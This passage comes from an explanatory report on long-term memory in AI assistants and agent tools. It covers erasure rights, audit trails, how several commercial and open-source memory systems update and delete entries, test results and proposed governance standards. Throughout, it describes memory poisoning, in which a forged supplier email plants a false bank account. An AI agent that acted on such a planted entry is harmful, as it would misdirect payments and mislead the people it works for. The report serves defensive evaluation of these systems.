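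The agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept all the required good memory in only 56.1%. The second figure varied widely with the software around the model. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, it was 93.3% under OpenClaw and 24.0% under Hermes-Agent. Correcting an entry counted as a success as well as deleting it, so a success does not always mean the entry was erased.

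A firm could test its assistant by planting details of an invented supplier, letting the nightly clean-up run for a few weeks, and then asking for the details to be deleted. It should then question the assistant and search the database files, the index and the backups for the planted text. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) also uses planted text to trace a leak to the original record or a summary.

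### The right to erasure and the audit trail

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or holds them unlawfully. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The right would not normally cover Arden's account number, which belongs to a company. It could cover a sole trader's account, the sales representative's mobile number or the note about the colleague's illness.

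An audit trail is meant to keep records intact, since a log that anyone can edit is poor evidence in a dispute over a payment. If the log uses a hash chain, erasing a record also breaks the chain.

The firm can reduce the conflict by separating the facts that justify a payment from everything else in the email. The payment record can keep the account, the amount and the approval for as long as the law requires, without the remark about a colleague's health. The firm can encrypt the rest before logging it and calculate the log's hashes from the encrypted text. It can then destroy the key to make the text unreadable without breaking the chain. An auditor can still confirm that a record existed at that point in the chain, but can no longer read it.

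Ameur and colleagues argue that destroying keys is stronger than issuing a deletion receipt, because even the operator can no longer read the data. But the operator loses access only if nobody has kept an old copy of the keys, which is very hard to prove. Whether destroying a key satisfies Article 17 is also a legal question that cannot be settled by a cryptographic proof.

Keeping a hash of the deleted text is not a safe alternative for short entries. The last four digits of an account number have only 10,000 possible values, so anyone who knew the wording of the Arden entry could hash every version and find the match almost instantly.

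### Keeping a record of the destruction

Archivists and records managers deal with this conflict by documenting the destruction itself. A destruction record, like the separation sheet left in place of a moved document, shows that something is missing for a known reason. It usually describes the material in general terms and gives the date, the rule and the person who authorised the destruction, so that an auditor can tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up. This invented record covers the note about the colleague's illness.

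| Field | What the record holds | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Material | One note, class "staff planning" | A more specific class, such as "staff health", would reveal the subject |
| Person concerned | Case 52 | The name, to anyone with the list of cases |
| Date | Erased 12 May | A link to events that week, such as a complaint |
| Rule | Request under Article 17 | That the person asked for the erasure |
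| Authorised by | Records manager | Little, unless only one department uses that manager |
| Derived entries | Two summaries erased, one rewritten | How widely the information had spread |
| Backups | Last copy expires 12 August | Where someone could still find the note until then |

Readers can infer a good deal about the note even from a record that contains none of its text, especially if they are colleagues who know the people involved. The firm should limit who can read these records and set a separate retention period for them. LinEra has a similar weakness, since its files still show when an erased item was created, how large it was and how many entries derived from it.

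The record also needs an internal identifier if the firm is to repeat the erasure after restoring a backup. The identifier would not stop the assistant from relearning the fact from a forwarded email. To prevent this, Saleh and colleagues tested a filter that stores a code calculated from the deleted value and a secret key, and rejects any new entry with the same value. The filter recognises only exact matches, so it would miss the same fact in different wording. Anyone who obtained the key could also use the code to test guesses about what the firm had erased.

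The assistant may need to know about a deletion too. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), coding agents lost part of the text they were working from, and sometimes mistook any fragments left behind for damage to the code and tried to repair it. With half of the tool output deleted, 67 of one agent's runs got stuck in loops, compared with eight when an explicit notice replaced the missing text. These deletions affected working text during a task, so the result may not carry over to long-term memory. For Arden, it seems useful to leave a notice that the firm has withdrawn the account number and that the assistant should ask the finance department. For the colleague's illness, it would be better to leave no notice, because the assistant might repeat it to anyone who asked.

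## What current memory systems record, check and delete

Most firms would probably buy a memory system for their assistant rather than build one. They could use a finished assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a developer tool, such as Mem0, Zep, LangMem, Letta or Amazon's AgentCore. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain in some detail how users can read and delete memories, but publish much less about how their assistants determine whether a memory is still true.

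### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved facts, which, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, "tend to go stale over time". Since June 2026, OpenAI has been rolling out a system in which a background process draws on past chats and rewrites memories as time passes. For example, it changes a planned July trip to Singapore to a past trip once July is over. This works because the memory includes a date. A memory such as "Supplier Arden is paid into the account ending 4471" has no date, so nothing in it would prompt a rewrite when Arden changes banks.

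The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT's score for keeping memories current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system, and its score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. OpenAI designed these tests. ChatGPT still falls well short of a perfect score on keeping memories current, which matters most for stale entries.

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026), users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. The summary omits some details, and the list of sources that may appear below an answer can also be incomplete. Those sources can include a connected Gmail account, so a forged email might influence an answer even if no one pastes it into a chat.

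Removing a fact from ChatGPT can take several steps, because deleting a chat may leave a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory does not delete the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but does not delete it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Claude now saves memories during a chat as short files, one per topic. Users can read, edit or delete each file, and a correction applies to every later conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The older version wrote one summary of a user's chats and updated it within 24 hours. Deleting a chat removed its contents from the summary at the next update. In the new version, entries stay when the chat they came from is deleted or expires, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search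 and memory to build on previous context*, as of August 2026. The new design makes errors easier to correct, but to remove information from a deleted or expired chat, the user now has to find and delete the entries that came from it.

It is also unclear when, if ever, a Claude memory expires. Anthropic writes that memory follows the same retention policies as chats, but also that entries outlast the chats they came from.

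Claude never saves financial account numbers, even if a user asks it to. A purchasing assistant with this rule would have to look up Arden's account number for each payment, which is safer anyway. Because the rule depends on an entry's subject and not its source, it would not stop a planted claim about Arden's payment terms.

Deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using information from it to personalise answers, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, updated in October 2026. Chats expire after 18 months by default, and users can change this to three months, 36 months or never. Instructions that a user asks Gemini to save stay until the user deletes them. Deleting or changing information in a connected app, such as an email in Gmail, may not affect Gemini until days later. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to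 three years, even if the user deletes it.

Google promises in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini will try to identify the connected sources of personal information in its answers so that people can verify them. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, warns that Gemini may sometimes show the label "Your saved info" by mistake. Users would therefore need to open the source itself before relying on the information for a payment.

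### The systems side by side

The table uses the three assistants' help pages, Murshed's tests of particular software releases, and the documents and tests described in earlier sections. "Unknown" means that these sources don't establish whether the system has the feature. The table has no column for whether an entry's origin limits what it can authorise, because the answer would be "unknown" in every row. Gemini lets users choose how often it asks permission before acting, with options from "Don't allow" to "Always allow", but Google does not link that choice to where a memory came from.

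| System | Valid time / recorded time / source | Checked before use | Default expiry | Deletion reaches derived entries | What users can see and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (October 2026) | In the wording of some memories / unknown / shown with some answers | Unknown | Unknown | Not always; a saved memory can outlast its chat | A partial summary and saved memories |
| Claude (August 2026) | Unknown / unknown / links to past chats it refers to | Unknown | Unclear | No; entries outlast their chat | Every topic |
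| Gemini (October 2026) | Unknown / unknown / shown with some answers | Unknown | 18 months for chats; none for saved instructions | Deleting a chat stops its use | A summary and saved instructions |
| Mem0 (release 2.0.11) | None returned / creation and update times / unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Deleted text stayed in a history table in one test | Depends on the application |
| Zep and Graphiti (Graphiti 0.29.2) | Yes / yes / yes | Default search ignores its own "invalid" marks | Unknown | For saved skills | Depends on the application |
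| LangMem (release 0.0.30) | Unknown / unknown / unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the application |
| Letta | Unknown / unknown / unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the application |
| Amazon AgentCore | Unknown / keeps a history / unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the application |
| GitHub Copilot (2026) | Unknown / date of last renewal / cited code or user's words | Facts about code, if the model follows its instructions | 28 days without use | Unknown | Can delete entries in settings |

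Zep's entry for deletion refers to a feature that Lin and colleagues describe. The feature links each part of a saved skill to records of the tasks that support it. If someone deletes one of those records, Zep withdraws the skill from search until it is repaired. Among the systems in the table, Zep comes closest to the truth maintenance described earlier, though this feature applies to skills and not to ordinary facts.

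### What Mem0 did with updates

A documented feature may not run in the version a developer installs. Murshed tested this by giving three of the developer tools the same 329 statements from StaleBench about 150 changing facts. Unless noted otherwise, Qwen2.5-14B ran inside each tool and also answered the questions.

Mem0's documentation describes a model that compares each new statement with similar stored memories, then adds, updates or deletes a memory, or does nothing. Release 0.1.118 works this way, and when given two statements about a cyclist's team, it kept only the newer one. Release 2.0.11 can only add memories when it processes new statements, so it kept both, and it ranked the old team first. Developers can still update a memory with a separate command.

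Over the full set of statements, the older release made 149 updates and 31 deletions and finished with 238 memories. The newer one made no updates or deletions and finished with 857, because it often split one statement into several memories.

Murshed first scored the two releases by source attribution, which labels each memory with the statement that triggered its last write and counts the memory as current if that statement is current. The older release ranked a current memory first for 91.3% of questions, and the newer one did so for 18.0%. But when Murshed scored the text of the memories instead, the figures were 57.3% for the older release and 48.0% for the newer one.

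The source attribution scores were inaccurate for both releases, for different reasons. In the older release, an update sometimes gave a memory the new statement's label but left the old text in place. In the Arden example, the entry would list the July notice as its source but still read 4471. In the newer release, 62% of the memories returned had a label that named a different subject from the one in the text. Murshed could not find the cause, but the labels were attached correctly in a smaller trial, so the 18.0% mostly reflects faulty labelling in the test.

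The results for answers were more moderate. Qwen2.5-14B answered 72.0% of questions correctly from the older release's memories and 62.7% from the newer one's. When the statements used short names, the newer release did better, at 58.0% to 50.0%.

An auditor who checked only the source labels would have approved many outdated entries. A digital signature would not have helped, because the software would have signed the wrong pairing of text and label. Catching these errors requires comparing each entry with its source, as Copilot tries to do with code.

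The choice of model also affected what Mem0 stored. Its standard instructions are to extract facts about the user. GLM-4.6 applied them strictly and extracted nothing from 307 of the 329 statements because they concerned other people and organisations. A purchasing assistant could fail in the same way, since most of what it needs to remember is about suppliers. After Murshed changed the instructions to include facts about anyone, GLM-4.6 rewrote the text properly when it updated memories, and both scoring methods gave 79.3%.

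### What Graphiti and LangMem did

Graphiti marked as invalid 157 of the 179 facts that new statements had replaced, but its default search ignored those marks. That search ranked the current fact first for only 34.7% of questions, compared with 46.0% for a plain similarity search of the original statements. For 96 of the 150 questions, it ranked a fact marked invalid above a valid one.

When Murshed moved the valid facts to the top of the same search results, the current fact came first for 83.3% of questions, and correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Graphiti already offers a filter for valid facts, so a developer may only need to turn it on. Without the filter, a purchasing assistant could pay into account 4471 even though its memory had recorded that the account was closed.

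Even with the valid facts on top, short names reduced the share of questions with the current fact first to 64.0%. Graphiti sometimes failed to recognise a short name and created a new entity for it.

LangMem, a memory library from LangChain, rewrites similar memories when a statement arrives and usually adds a new one too. It made 375 updates and finished with 327 memories, almost one per statement. The current value came first for 77.3% of questions, and 83.3% of the answers were correct. But LangMem also stored guesses that nobody had stated, such as that the user was probably interested in cycling.

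With GLM-4.6, LangMem merged facts into long histories. One memory listed a racing career from Honda in 2000 to Petronas Yamaha in 2021. The top memory included both current and outdated values for 72.0% of questions, and accuracy fell to 61.3%. About a quarter of the top memories also included years after 2020, when the supplied data ended, because the model had added facts from its training.

Some of those additions were true, and the benchmark probably marked some answers as wrong that were correct for the present day. The additions are still a problem for provenance, because an entry can mix facts from its listed source with facts whose origin the system can't identify. If a model added a supplier's old address from its training data, a reader might assume the address came from the contract listed as the source.

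Murshed also rebuilt a research method called ERASE, which reviews the five stored facts closest to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. With GLM-4.6, ERASE ranked the current value first for 95.3% of questions, better than any of the three products. With Qwen2.5-14B, the search results for 13.3% of questions contained no version of the relevant fact, because the model had deleted facts unrelated to the new statement.

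A simple filter applied after the search worked even better in this test. Murshed matched the name in each question to the memories and kept only the newest memory about that person or organisation. Accuracy rose from 72.0% to 90.0% for Mem0's older release and from 62.7% to 99.3% for the newer one, with no extra model calls. Like other rules that match on a name alone, this one would not suit a supplier file. It also relies on the newest statement being the current one, which was true of all 150 facts.

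These results come from a small set of facts, mostly tested with one fairly weak model, and a later release could behave quite differently. A firm should therefore record which release it tested and repeat the test on each new release, using its own kind of data. Two statements about one supplier's account, the second changing a detail in the first, would be enough to show whether an update replaces the old value and whether a search then returns the new value.

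### Five requirements for governing memory

Lin and colleagues propose a broader standard called Verifiable Memory Governance. They define its five requirements formally so that an evaluator can test a system against them.

First, every entry must have an authenticated source, and the system must check that this source is allowed to write it. Claude's protections depend instead on the subject of a memory. It asks users to opt in before it saves sensitive topics and refuses to save some kinds of information at all. None of the three assistants' help pages describes a check on whether the sender of an email in a connected account was allowed to supply a fact.

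The second requirement is that an authorised auditor can trace each entry to the original information, through any summaries or merges. Graphiti's links to source material are a good start. ChatGPT's source list helps a user understand an answer, but it is too incomplete for an audit. Anthropic does not log members' edits to their own memories in organisations using Claude, so an administrator may be unable to tell when someone changed an entry.

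Retrieval should also return only entries that the person, organisation or program asking has permission to use. Lin and colleagues call each of these a principal. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and an organisation's owners cannot view members' individual memories. Mem0 and the other developer tools leave more to whoever builds the application, who must ensure that one customer's search cannot return another's entries.

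Remembered permissions can also become outdated. Lin and colleagues suggest testing a project assistant with three versions of the same history, in which a colleague keeps access to a file, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. In the third version, an assistant that relied on its memory of the colleague losing access might keep refusing them after access had been restored. A test that checked only for leaks would miss this mistake.

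The fourth requirement, rollback, is the ability to restore an earlier state of the memory while keeping all later erasures and access changes in force. The erased note about a colleague's illness, for example, could not return. ChatGPT offers a version history for saved memories on some plans, though OpenAI does not explain how it treats later deletions. Claude users can export their memory as a backup, but they cannot undo a full reset.

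The last requirement is verified forgetting. Before testing, the evaluator sets a limit, ε, on how often questions may still reveal the deleted information:

Pr(a test question reveals the deleted information) ≤ ε

Ruling out a leak rate above a 1% limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent questions without a leak. A hundred are too few, because a system that leaked 1% of the time would pass that test about 37% of the time. The result also applies only to the kinds of question and access the evaluator tested, so questioning ChatGPT would reveal nothing about its deletion logs. The three assistants' help pages explain how to delete memories but give no results from tests of this kind.

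A memory that stored almost nothing, for example by rejecting every supplier's email, could meet most of these requirements and look very secure. Lin and colleagues therefore also require the agent to perform useful work to a set standard, and to fall below that standard when its memory is off.

The biggest gap is that none of the five requires an entry to be true or current. An account number that the finance department entered before Arden changed banks could meet all five. Lin and colleagues recognise that an agent should also check an entry's factual basis before acting on it, but they don't include this check in the five requirements. It should be a requirement for a purchasing assistant, which could otherwise rely on a well-documented entry and pay the wrong account.

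Seven of the eight authors work at MemTensor, a Shanghai company that develops memory for AI. They cite MemCubes, which some of them helped develop, as a way to support audits and rollback. This does not make the requirements wrong, and several are demanding enough to expose weaknesses in any commercial product. But a firm that sells memory systems can promise records and controls more easily than it can promise that its customers' facts are correct, so a similar standard from people who do not sell such systems would be useful.

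### OWASP's category for memory poisoning

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning as risk ASI06 for AI agents. OWASP Agent Memory Guard, open-source software for this risk, had a release in August 2026. Lin and colleagues cite it as an industry reference for integrity checks, policy enforcement, snapshots and rollback.

The documentation for the systems in the table only partly covers these protections. Amazon advises developers to add their own integrity codes to sensitive entries. Claude enforces a policy on what it may save, and ChatGPT's version history may allow limited rollback. Graphiti keeps old facts, but that alone is not enough to restore the whole memory to an earlier state.

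Of the four protections, only policy enforcement could have stopped the forged Arden email at the start, and only if the policy barred unconfirmed emails from supplying bank details.
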